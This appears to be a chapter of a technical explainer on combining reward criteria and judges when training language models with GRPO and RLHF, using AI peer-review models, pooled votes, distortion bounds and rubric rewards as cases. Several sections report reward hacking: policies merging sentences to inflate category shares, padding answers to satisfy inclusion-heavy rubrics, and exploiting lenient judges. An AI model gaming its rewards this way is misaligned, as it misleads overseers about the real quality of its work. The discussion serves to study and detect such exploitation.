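The later survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* simplifies the result. It lists criticism among the qualities that the human-aligned reward measures, and reports that the training produces reviews "better aligned with nuanced human preferences". The reward measured criticism, but the fitted weights almost removed it from the score. No human readers compared either trained model's reviews with anyone else's, and the model that the researchers preferred hadn't used the votes.

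### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A weight means little without the spread of the score it multiplies. GRPO compares reviews of the same paper, so a criterion affects training only if its score varies within the group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how strongly each criterion correlates with the advantage, the number that GRPO uses to make a text more or less probable. For large groups, the correlation is

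(σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

σᵢ is the standard deviation of criterion i after weighting, σ is the standard deviation of the total reward, and Xᵢ is the sum of criterion i's covariances with all the other criteria. If the criteria are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ, so the criterion with the largest σᵢ has the most influence.

For the review models, suppose that within a group the standard deviation is 0.10 for each of the eight sentence shares and 0.005 for METEOR, and that the nine scores are uncorrelated. These standard deviations are invented, but actual METEOR scores are much smaller than the others.

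| Criterion | Correlation with advantage, equal weights | Correlation with advantage, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Suggestions | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| METEOR | 0.02 | 0.91 |

With equal weights, METEOR therefore contributes very little to the reward, accounting for 0.034 of the trained model's total of 3.884, or less than 1%. The experiment is best understood as comparing a reward dominated by word overlap with one in which word overlap barely counts.

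Differences in scale also account for part of METEOR's large fitted weight, since a score that varies by a few hundredths needs a large multiplier to affect a prediction. When the researchers repeated the fit on rescaled scores, METEOR's weight fell only from 8.67 to 7.42, and the weight on criticism stayed at 0.01.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of unequal score spreads when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese. They rewarded the models for accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it answered in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time.

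They correct for this by subtracting each criterion's group mean and dividing by its standard deviation before adding the criteria together. The accuracy score then rose slightly to 0.66, readability rose to 0.69, and GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model 68.8% of the time. Taechoyotin and Acuna also suggest normalising their criteria in future work, but this makes sense only if every criterion should have equal influence. For peer review it could backfire, because it would give METEOR as much influence as criticism, and the resulting policy might well repeat the manuscript more than the equal-weight model did.

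### Praise under equal weights

The equal-weight model became more critical but also far more complimentary, with praise in 60.5% of its sentences, compared with 12.9% of the human reviewers' sentences. Human reviewers wrote about three sentences with praise for every five with criticism, while each trained model wrote about ten. Taechoyotin and Acuna wanted to correct excessive praise in AI reviews, but by this measure neither set of weights did.

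With equal weights, one more sentence of praise adds the same reward as one more sentence of criticism. Praise is presumably easier to produce, since calling an experiment convincing doesn't require understanding it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report that when one objective is much easier than the others, training often improves mainly that one, and that even a large difference in weights may not prevent this. During GRPO with equal weights, praise rose by 34 percentage points and criticism by 8. The classifier for criticism was also the least accurate of the eight in one of Severin and colleagues' tests, so rewards for genuine criticism may have been less consistent.

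Sentence shares also create an incentive to combine topics in one sentence. For example, a review might consist of two sentences, "The paper is well written" and "The baselines have no error bars". If the classifiers find praise and presentation in the first, and criticism and results in the second, each of the four categories has a share of 50%, for a total of 2. Joining the sentences with "but" raises every share to 100% and the total to 4, although the author learns nothing new.

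The equal-weight model's scores are consistent with this tactic. Its sentences fit about 3.9 categories on average, compared with 1.6 for human reviewers' sentences. Taechoyotin and Acuna quote the opening "The paper is well written but..." as an example from the highest-scoring reviews. The model's sentences could instead contain more information, and the scores can't distinguish between these explanations. A count of distinct, correct objections would help too, because joining two sentences wouldn't change it.

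In this experiment, equal weights probably produced more readable reviews than the fitted weights did, mainly because they gave METEOR so little influence. This is weak evidence that equal weights are better in general, because weights fitted to the same votes without METEOR, or with length as a separate term, might have produced a very different model.

### The 2026 successor

Equal weights didn't protect criticism in the next version of the system. For *REM-CTX*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same nine criteria and added three more rewards. One is for writing out reasoning before the review, and the other two are for comments that agree with supplied descriptions of the paper's figures and with a supplied assessment of its novelty. All the rewards had equal weights. On 234 papers from computer science, biology and physics, the model had the highest total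 quality score of the seven systems compared. That score was also part of its training reward, which gave it an advantage over the four systems that only prompted a commercial model.

Criticism was the only criterion that declined over the seven passes through the training data. It correlated negatively with agreement with the novelty assessment and with most of the other criteria, including praise, importance and results. Taechoyotin and Acuna infer that training reduced criticism in favour of other rewards.

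These correlations are weaker evidence of a trade-off than they appear. The researchers calculated them across training epochs, and any score that falls will correlate negatively with any score that rises over the same period. They also standardised each score, which makes a small decline look as steep as a large one. They still thought the finished model's reviews were more critical than those of untrained Qwen3-8B, so the total decline may have been modest.

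The paper's comparison gives little support for blaming the novelty reward, even though a reviewer who challenges a favourable assessment loses points. Agreement with the novelty assessment was 0.56 with both context rewards and 0.58 with neither, so the reward apparently didn't increase the agreement it was meant to encourage.

The covariance term in the formula from *MO-GRPO* offers another explanation. Suppose a reward sums scores for praise, importance and criticism, which have equal weights and equal variances. Praise and importance often occur in the same sentence, so suppose they correlate at 0.5, while criticism correlates at −0.3 with each. Praise and importance then each correlate at 0.72 with the advantage, while criticism correlates at only 0.24. If criticism correlated at −0.5 with the other two, its correlation with the advantage would be zero despite its equal weight. The formula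 requires correlations among reviews of the same paper, which Taechoyotin and Acuna don't report, so this remains a hypothesis about their model.

They recommend grouping the criteria in future work. Praise and importance tend to rise together, so if they shared one weight, criticism would no longer compete with both separately. Newer commercial models may also need less of this training to produce criticism. In the 2025 experiment, only 5.8% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's sentences contained criticism. In 2026, systems built on Sonnet 4.5 were among the strongest on that criterion without any reinforcement learning on these rewards.

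## Rules for combining criteria and judges

Both peer review models were trained on a sum of criteria, so extra praise could offset a missing objection in a review's total score. That may be acceptable for some pairs of criteria, since an author can forgive a perceptive review for being blunt, but courtesy doesn't make up for overlooking a fatal flaw.

Suppose two reviews have scores from 0 to 1 for courtesy and for criticism. The lopsided review scores 0.9 and 0.1, and the balanced one scores 0.5 on both. Which one wins depends on the rule for combining the scores:

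| Rule | Lopsided review | Balanced review |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of logarithms | −2.41 | −1.39 |
| Courtesy counts only if criticism reaches 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weights of 0.8 on courtesy and 0.2 on criticism | 0.74 | 0.50 |

### Standardised sums

Liu and colleagues standardise the scores for each criterion separately before adding them, as in the corrected translation training described earlier. If one text in a group of two meets no criteria, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or two, while separate standardisation gives it twice the advantage for meeting two. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, this change raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%.

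Standardising doesn't favour balanced texts, though. If the standard deviation within the group is 0.2 for courtesy and 0.1 for criticism, the lopsided review leads by 2 standard deviations on courtesy and trails by 4 on criticism, so it loses. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it would win.

### Diminishing returns

A sum of logarithms favours balance, because raising a low score increases the total more than raising a high one by the same amount. Increasing the share of critical sentences from 5% to 15% adds 1.10 to the total, while increasing the share of praise from 60% to 70% adds only 0.15. With the optimisation pressure k at 1, a policy that initially wrote the two reviews in the table equally often would, after training, write the balanced one 2.8 times as often as the other.

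Plain logarithms fail when a score is zero. The review that names the missing control contains no praise, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it would lose to any review with a single kind word and a trace of everything else. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this by comparing each text with a reference text for the same request. If r is the text's Bradley-Terry score on one criterion and r_ref is the reference's score, the transformed score is

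log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref))))

The transformed score is the logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers the text to the reference on a given criterion. If the judgements are independent for a given text, adding the transformed scores gives the log-probability that the text beats the reference on every criterion. Suppose one review beats the reference 90% of the time on both courtesy and criticism, while another does so 99% of the time on courtesy and 45% on criticism. Their raw scores have the same sum. But the first review beats the reference on both criteria 81% of the time and the second only about 45% of the time, so the transformed sum is higher for the first.

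The independence assumption is doubtful for reviews. A judge who doesn't see why a missing control matters will probably give a reviewer's objection about it low scores for both accuracy and importance.

The transformation also limits the reward for texts that are already good. If one text beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, training on raw scores with k at 1 multiplies the second text's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on transformed scores raises it by only 1%. Few reward models could reliably tell two such texts apart, so the smaller change seems right.

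Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both criteria. In separate runs with one criterion each, the transformation also reduced two shortcuts, answering in lists and telling users to see a professional. The judge for the combined test was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

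The choice of reference matters. For the combined runs, Wang and colleagues set it at the estimated median or 75th percentile of the starting model's responses to each request. In a test on helpfulness alone, using zero as the reference for every request did worse than not transforming the scores. This makes sense because Bradley-Terry scores for different requests aren't comparable.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, combined diminishing returns with a threshold. Below the threshold, each point of harmlessness counted double, and above it the reward grew only logarithmically. They left the helpfulness score unchanged. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge preferred the resulting 2-billion-parameter model to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness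 and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties.

Removing the diminishing returns barely changed either measure, but removing the double penalty made the model dodge questions and severely reduced its helpfulness. The main comparison was with an unweighted sum, so giving harmlessness a larger weight might have achieved some of the same gain.

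### Minimum thresholds

A stricter rule rewards one criterion only when another has reached a set level. Liu and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for solving mathematics problems and keeping its answers under 4,000 tokens. Staying under the limit was easier than solving the problems, and halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how many answers ran over.

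Another version of the training rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, accuracy was 55.4% before training, 53.1% after training with the ordinary sum of rewards, and 57.7% after training with this condition. The share of answers over the length limit was 0.2% with the ordinary sum and 12.3% with the condition. The accuracy gain on AIME is weak evidence of a general improvement, because a year's AIME has only 30 problems, and on four other tests the condition changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

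The same rule could reward courtesy only in reviews that name a paper's most serious flaw. It would need a detector for such flaws, as the penalty on agreement does, and a threshold that the policy can meet. If no review in a group meets the threshold, every review gets zero for courtesy, and the policy learns nothing about tone from that paper.

### Weights that change

Someone asking about a medicine's side effects needs accuracy more than warmth, while someone asking for help with a condolence letter may need the reverse. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a text on 19 criteria. A small network sets the weight of each criterion based on the request. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1.

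Wordier texts also scored higher on most of the criteria. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each criterion's score, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation with verbosity to zero. This removes the advantage of padding, but it may also remove credit for detail, because a review needs more words to describe a control experiment than to call for "more controls".

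ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Accuracy on the benchmark's harder chat comparisons rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. The researchers didn't report results for a version with the same 19 criteria and fixed weights, so the gain may come more from the criteria than from adjusting their weights. They also didn't train a policy on the scores.

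Request-dependent weights can't correct the judges, either. The network learned them from preference pairs, so if voters rewarded courtesy whenever someone asked for a review, it would give courtesy a high weight on those requests.

Several methods from 2026 change the weights as training proceeds instead of by request. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each criterion's weight by

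(1 − s)^γ

where s is the criterion's current average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ sets how strongly the weight falls as the average rises. They apply these weights to separately standardised scores. In mathematics training, their method gave higher accuracy than Liu and colleagues' fixed weights in 12 of 15 comparisons, though with only one training run per configuration.

In the equal-weight review model, praise had reached 60.5% of sentences and criticism 31.0%. Setting γ to 1 would give them weights of 0.40 and 0.69. A review 1.2 standard deviations above its group on praise and 0.8 below on criticism would get a slightly negative total from these two criteria, instead of the positive total it gets under equal weights.

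METEOR would get the largest weight, 0.97, because its average score was only 0.034, even though no review of sensible length could score anywhere near 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the unused part of a score's range may not be achievable. A developer would have to estimate a realistic maximum for each criterion before setting the weights.

### Coverage and false alarms in code criticism

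Some trade-offs remain whatever the formula. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and then ranked critiques of them. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the critic against it with PPO. When they used the critic, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

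learned score + m · number of problems flagged

If one critique flags two problems and has a learned score of 1.0, and another flags five and scores 0.4, the second wins once m is above 0.2. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of m, and the resulting critiques flagged an average of two to five problems. Higher values gave more complete critiques, but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. Without this search, the trained critic made fewer false claims but could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs.

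McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between false alarms and missed flaws would be best for training better models. The best balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm may take an author an hour to check, while a missed flaw may invalidate the paper.

Using the bonus only to choose among finished critiques was a sensible precaution, because a critic trained with the bonus in its reward could have learned to split one problem into three.

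Contractors who started from the critic model's draft often deleted some of its comments, and their critiques had fewer false claims than similarly complete critiques from the model alone.

### What pooled votes hide

Developers also choose a rule for combining judges, perhaps without noticing, when they fit a single score to everyone's votes. The reward model receives the request and the two texts but not the voter's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context".

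Suppose lay judges choose the gentle review over the specific one 65% of the time and experts do so 15% of the time. If experts cast a share e of the votes, the pool chooses the gentle review at a rate of

0.65 · (1 − e) + 0.15 · e = 0.65 − 0.5e

When experts cast 20% of the votes, the gentle review wins 55% of comparisons and scores 0.20 higher than the specific review. The two reviews tie at 30%, and above that the specific review scores higher.

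Near this point, small changes in recruitment have large effects on the trained policy. With β at 0.1, a typical setting, and a base policy that writes both reviews equally often, the exact solution writes the gentle review 73% of the time if experts cast 25% of the votes. Raising the experts' share to 35% lowers this to 27%, even though no judge has changed their mind.

When there are more than two texts, the fitted scores rank them by Borda count, which is the average probability that a text beats each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for a reward model flexible enough to give every text its own score, fitted to unlimited votes on evenly sampled pairs. Each text's single score has to account for all of its comparisons, so a text that wins more often overall gets a higher score.

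Results against a third text can therefore reverse the order of the first two. Suppose the pool prefers the specific review to the gentle one by 52% to 48%. Suppose also that the gentle review beats an empty review 90% of the time, while the specific one beats it 80% of the time. The gentle review then has the higher average win rate, 69% to 66%, despite losing the direct comparison.

This gives judges a reason to vote dishonestly. A judge who wants gentle reviews to win could vote for the empty review over the specific one to lower the specific review's average. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known in elections that use the Borda count.

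Scores fitted to pooled preferences rank texts by their average value to the population if people's individual tastes add the same kind of random variation to every text. The ranking can be wrong when a few people care much more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for students from low-income families, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. The majority gains slightly, while some poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

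### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad this can get. They assume that each person values each text between 0 and 1 and votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The score gap in the formula is c times the difference in value, so votes follow values more reliably when c is higher. Distortion is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy that training produces. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy achieves half the average value of the best permitted policy.

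Some loss is unavoidable, because votes record strong preferences only weakly. Let c be 5, and suppose that 20% of readers value review A at 1 and every other review at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other review at 0.1. Against any other review, A wins 99% of the first group's votes and 38% of the second group's, or 50% overall. Every pair of reviews therefore ties, even though A's average value is 0.20, 2.5 times the 0.08 of each other review. If each person votes only once, no training method can identify A from the votes.

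Gölz and colleagues proved that with one vote per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is 2.53 when c is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It fits no score, and instead looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons.

The guarantees for ordinary RLHF are weaker. Without a limit on how far the policy can move from the base policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the same expression, or 6.4 when c is 5. With such a limit, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with c. This happens when most votes compare texts with a kind that the base policy almost never writes. The fitted scores then describe those comparisons well but can be wrong about the texts the policy does write. Collecting votes on the policy's own texts should help, although Gölz and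 colleagues leave open how much. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

These are worst cases, and real preferences may cause much smaller losses. Nash learning also doesn't settle whose votes should count. If the pool chooses the gentle review 55% of the time, Nash learning will favour the gentle review too.

### Keeping the groups apart

Recording who cast each vote lets a developer use other rules. The table applies them to the gentle and specific reviews, with experts casting 20% of the votes.

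| Rule | Gentle review's score minus specific review's |
|---|---|
| Pool all votes equally | +0.20 |
| Count each expert vote twice | −0.07 |
| Fit one score per group and average the two | −0.56 |
| Fit one score that protects the worst-fitted group | 0 |
| Keep a separate score for each group | +0.62 for lay judges, −1.73 for experts |

Weighting votes by group is the simplest option. It makes the choice explicit, but it guarantees a good fit only to the weighted average that the developer chose, and it wastes data. If experts cast 200 of 1,000 votes and each expert vote counts five times as much as any other, the result is about as precise as one based on 560 equally weighted votes.

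Averaging the groups' scores produces a tie when experts have 26% of the weight, while averaging their votes produces one at 30%, because an 85% majority counts for more on the Bradley-Terry scale than it does as a share of votes. This extra influence is reasonable if strong agreement means the difference matters, but experts could also agree unanimously about something trivial.

Protecting the worst-off group usually means minimising the largest loss in any one group. In this example, any positive score gap fits the experts worse than a gap of zero, and any negative gap fits the lay judges worse. The largest loss is therefore smallest at a gap of zero, however many people are in each group. Training then doesn't change how often the policy produces each review. Neither group gets a worse policy than it started with, but the experts' knowledge of which review is right has no effect.

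Training a separate reward model for each group preserves that group's preferences, but it requires enough votes from every group, and the developer has to know which group a user belongs to before choosing a model. Overlapping groups make this harder, because ten yes-or-no characteristics can define up to 1,024 combinations, many of which would have hardly any voters.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid this with a single policy that accounts for the user's group memberships. With enough votes, every group gets the distortion bound that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population, even if the groups overlap. The bound is relative to each group's own best fixed mix of responses, and distortion approaches 1 when a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give them.

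The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This is a useful gain, but choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing a review.

The formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. The number of groups has little effect on how many votes are needed, but a group with a tenth as many members needs ten times as many votes in total for the same precision. A simple example has one request with four possible responses, five groups and no limit on how far the policy can move. In this case, Brodkey and colleagues' formula requires about a million votes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no fixed alternative beats the policy by more than 55 to 45 in a group containing a fifth of the users. The guarantee is probably very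 conservative, but it's of little practical use when it requires that many votes.

### Modelling disagreement

When nobody recorded who voted, a reward model can still estimate how much judges disagree about a text. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to give each text a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, a text has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that text A beats text B is

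Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model can then account for evenly split votes on two texts by giving them wide distributions, even if their means differ.

They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness votes, 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness votes, and 53% when it was trained on both. The lower figure for the combined data correctly indicated that the data mixed two standards. This is only indirect evidence that the method would detect a split between experts and lay judges, who may disagree even when answering the same question.

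A developer can also use the spread to avoid risky texts by scoring each one at the low end of its distribution. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful response above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to defeat safety training. One of the new models did so on 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile of each response's distribution, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points below the ordinary model's. When the same model used the average instead, the figure was 32.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

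Cautious scoring, which rates a text by a low percentile of its scores instead of the mean, could be harmful for peer review. Suppose a specific review has a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because experts value its objection and lay judges dislike it, while a gentle review has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At the 1st percentile, the specific review scores −3.0 and the gentle one −0.5. Training would then favour reviews that nobody dislikes. It would be better to send the texts with the widest spread of scores to experts.

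### Whether expert votes should count for more

The main argument for giving experts' votes extra weight is that lay judges' votes on facts they can't check may be mistakes rather than tastes that a fair system should protect. Counting every vote equally isn't neutral either, because the result then depends on the budget. If an expert vote costs ten times as much as a lay vote and a developer spends equally on both groups, experts cast only 9% of the votes and the gentle review wins 60% of comparisons.

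One argument against giving experts' whole votes more weight is that it also gives them more influence over matters of taste. Experts often disagree with each other, and there are usually few of them, so a large weight can turn one person's habits into the policy's standard. Extra weight also makes dishonest voting more effective.

Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program, but they sometimes didn't know the relevant software libraries well enough to find the bugs.

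The arguments for extra weight seem stronger for claims that experts can check, and the arguments against it seem stronger for everything else. Asking separate questions makes it possible to treat the two differently, which a single weight on an overall vote doesn't allow. For the medicine leaflet mentioned earlier, one reward model could be trained on the pharmacists' judgements and another on the patients', with clarity rewarded only in leaflets that pass a threshold for accuracy. The mathematics experiments suggest that such a condition can work where changing the weights doesn't. However, those experiments had an exact test of correctness, whereas a model of pharmacists' judgements would make mistakes that the policy could learn to exploit.

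Developers can also help lay judges find errors instead of giving their judgments less weight. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. A critic can also mislead every judge in the same way, and pooling more votes would not correct that error.

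## Rewards from rubrics, expert edits and revisions

A vote doesn't record the judge's reasons, so some developers instead base the reward on a written list of requirements, an expert's corrections to a draft, or what the recipient did with the feedback. All three carry more information than a vote, but each leaves out something different.

### A separate rubric for each weakness

Ma and colleagues trained their small reviewing model on about 40,000 criticisms from reviews of 15,819 papers, each paired with the authors' reply. Reviewers often say what is wrong without saying how to fix it, but the replies often describe a fix. From each pair, GPT-5.4 wrote a diagnosis and a suggestion of what to change, where and how. Ma and colleagues did not give the replies to the trained model. They used 90% of the examples for fine-tuning and kept the rest for GRPO.

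GPT-5.4 wrote a new rubric for each example in the GRPO stage. Its prompt included several of the fine-tuned model's attempts and two reference answers, so the requirements could target mistakes the model was making. Each rubric has hard constraints, such as not inventing content, and soft requirements with weights that add up to 1. A response that breaks a hard constraint gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, GPT-5.4 scores each soft requirement from 1 to 5, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

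For the memory-module paper, a rubric might give a weight of 0.4 to noticing that the networks differ in size, 0.4 to proposing a baseline with a matching parameter count, and 0.2 to saying where the paper should report the result. The specific review would probably score 5, 5 and 1, which rescale to 1, 1 and 0, for a reward of 0.8. The warm review would get a reward of 0, and so would the specific review if it also cited a table that the paper doesn't contain.

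The requirements can be very narrow. In an example from a paper about point clouds, a specific rubric requires the response to point out that one synthetic experiment has no numerical results, and to propose a test that varies curvature or sharp edges. A generic rubric rewards asking for more quantitative results, which a policy could request in the same words for hundreds of papers.

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. One was a direct score from GPT-5.4 and the other a fixed rubric for every paper. GPT-5.4 also graded the results:

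| Training | Diagnosis, technical accuracy | Diagnosis, overall | Suggestions, actionability | Suggestions, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, fixed rubric | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| GRPO, direct score | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO, rubric for each weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric did worse than fine-tuning alone on three of the four measures, so writing criteria down doesn't help by itself. The direct score produced more than half of the specific rubrics' gain without any rubric. Why the direct score did so much better than the fixed rubric is unclear, since GPT-5.4 judged general qualities such as accuracy and actionability in both cases. The circular grading described earlier also favours the specific rubrics.

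Human ratings give a more cautious estimate. Reviewers who had not seen the original reviews or replies identified 175 weaknesses in 50 papers from 2025 and 2026. Two annotators then rated each model's comments from 0 to 2 without knowing which model had written them:

| Model | Weakness is real | Technically correct | Fix is sufficient | Useful to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, same output format | 1.67 | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
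| Fine-tuning only | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| Fine-tuning, then rubric reward | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

The final model outperforms GPT-5.1 almost entirely on advice, and more than half of that lead existed before training with the rubric reward. Technical accuracy hardly changed at any stage. The final model made a technical error in 28.0% of its comments and GPT-5.1 in 29.1%, a difference of two comments. Ma and colleagues name technical judgement as the main remaining gap. In a separate blind test on 100 cases, 74% of their model's responses were scientifically valid and gave a concrete revision, compared with 55% of GPT-5.1's. The training therefore seems to have taught the model to turn a correct diagnosis into usable advice, but not to judge the science better.

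The model also tends to present one possible fix as the only one. It did so in 17.1% of its comments, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.1. The rate was 19.4% after fine-tuning alone, so the rubrics didn't cause the problem. A more likely cause is the use of authors' replies, since each reply describes only the fix its authors chose. In the memory-module example, the model would turn "you could test this by adding ordinary layers" into an instruction, even though shrinking the memory network would also work.

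The model is also limited in what it can learn to criticise, because the benchmark contains only weaknesses that authors answered with a concrete action. This excludes disputes about novelty, deep conceptual disagreements and flaws that no revision can repair. Ma and colleagues selected 50 cases in which the authors' reply was inadequate, and found that the model extended or rejected the authors' solution in 66% of them. That is mildly reassuring, but annotators labelled another 28% as following a sufficient reply, even though the cases were meant to have inadequate ones.

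Someone has to tell the model which type of weakness to look for. In 360 cases where the paper didn't have that weakness, the model still reported one about 22% of the time. Its training included no examples where the right answer was that nothing was wrong.

### How policies exploit rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric either by fooling the model that applies it or by meeting every requirement with a text that is worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three leading models served as a reference panel.

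Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the requirements that the training judge newly counted as met were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

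The judges made three kinds of mistakes. They passed a requirement with several parts when the answer met only some of them (36.0% of mistakes), credited something the answer had only implied (34.6%), or accepted a related point in place of the exact one (29.4%). The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. A judge could easily make the first kind of mistake on a requirement that a review "identify the extra parameters and propose a matched baseline", and a developer could prevent this by splitting the requirement in two.

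A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

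The rubrics' contents may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on verified correctness or on leaving something out. Even in HealthBench's rubrics, 76% of the weight rewards inclusion. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. A policy can earn most of the reward by adding material, and after training, answers were longer and contained more false claims.

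Mahmoud and colleagues describe this link as a correlation and ran each configuration only once. No people took part in the comparison of judging with and without rubrics, so the evidence that answers got worse depends on the panel's own preferences. Still, such a large reversal is hard to dismiss when the same models gave both verdicts. Ma and colleagues' hard constraint against invented content provides part of what these rubrics lacked, which may be one reason their model's technical errors didn't increase.

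Developers can look for the first kind of exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge is equally lenient throughout, the gap between their scores stays constant, so only a widening gap counts as a warning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study exploitation under controlled conditions by building known biases into the judge, which lets them identify when a policy starts to exploit those biases.

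Mahmoud and colleagues also found a useful measure that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The measure tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it levelled off or reversed around the time the panel's scores peaked. It wouldn't reveal a requirement missing from the rubric, though, because the difference also shrinks when a policy learns an incomplete rubric.

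*Rubric Dropout* also leaves out a random subset of requirements at each step, so the policy never trains on the same list twice. This may make a judge's errors harder to exploit, but it can't add requirements that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins, which addresses omissions more directly if the repair process finds them.

### What expert edits add to a vote

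Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on expert edits, which show what should change in a text. Their data consist of 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction that trained writers had edited, each scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after. In one example, the editor cut a comparison between the rain and the narrator's heartbeat, among other things, and the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0.

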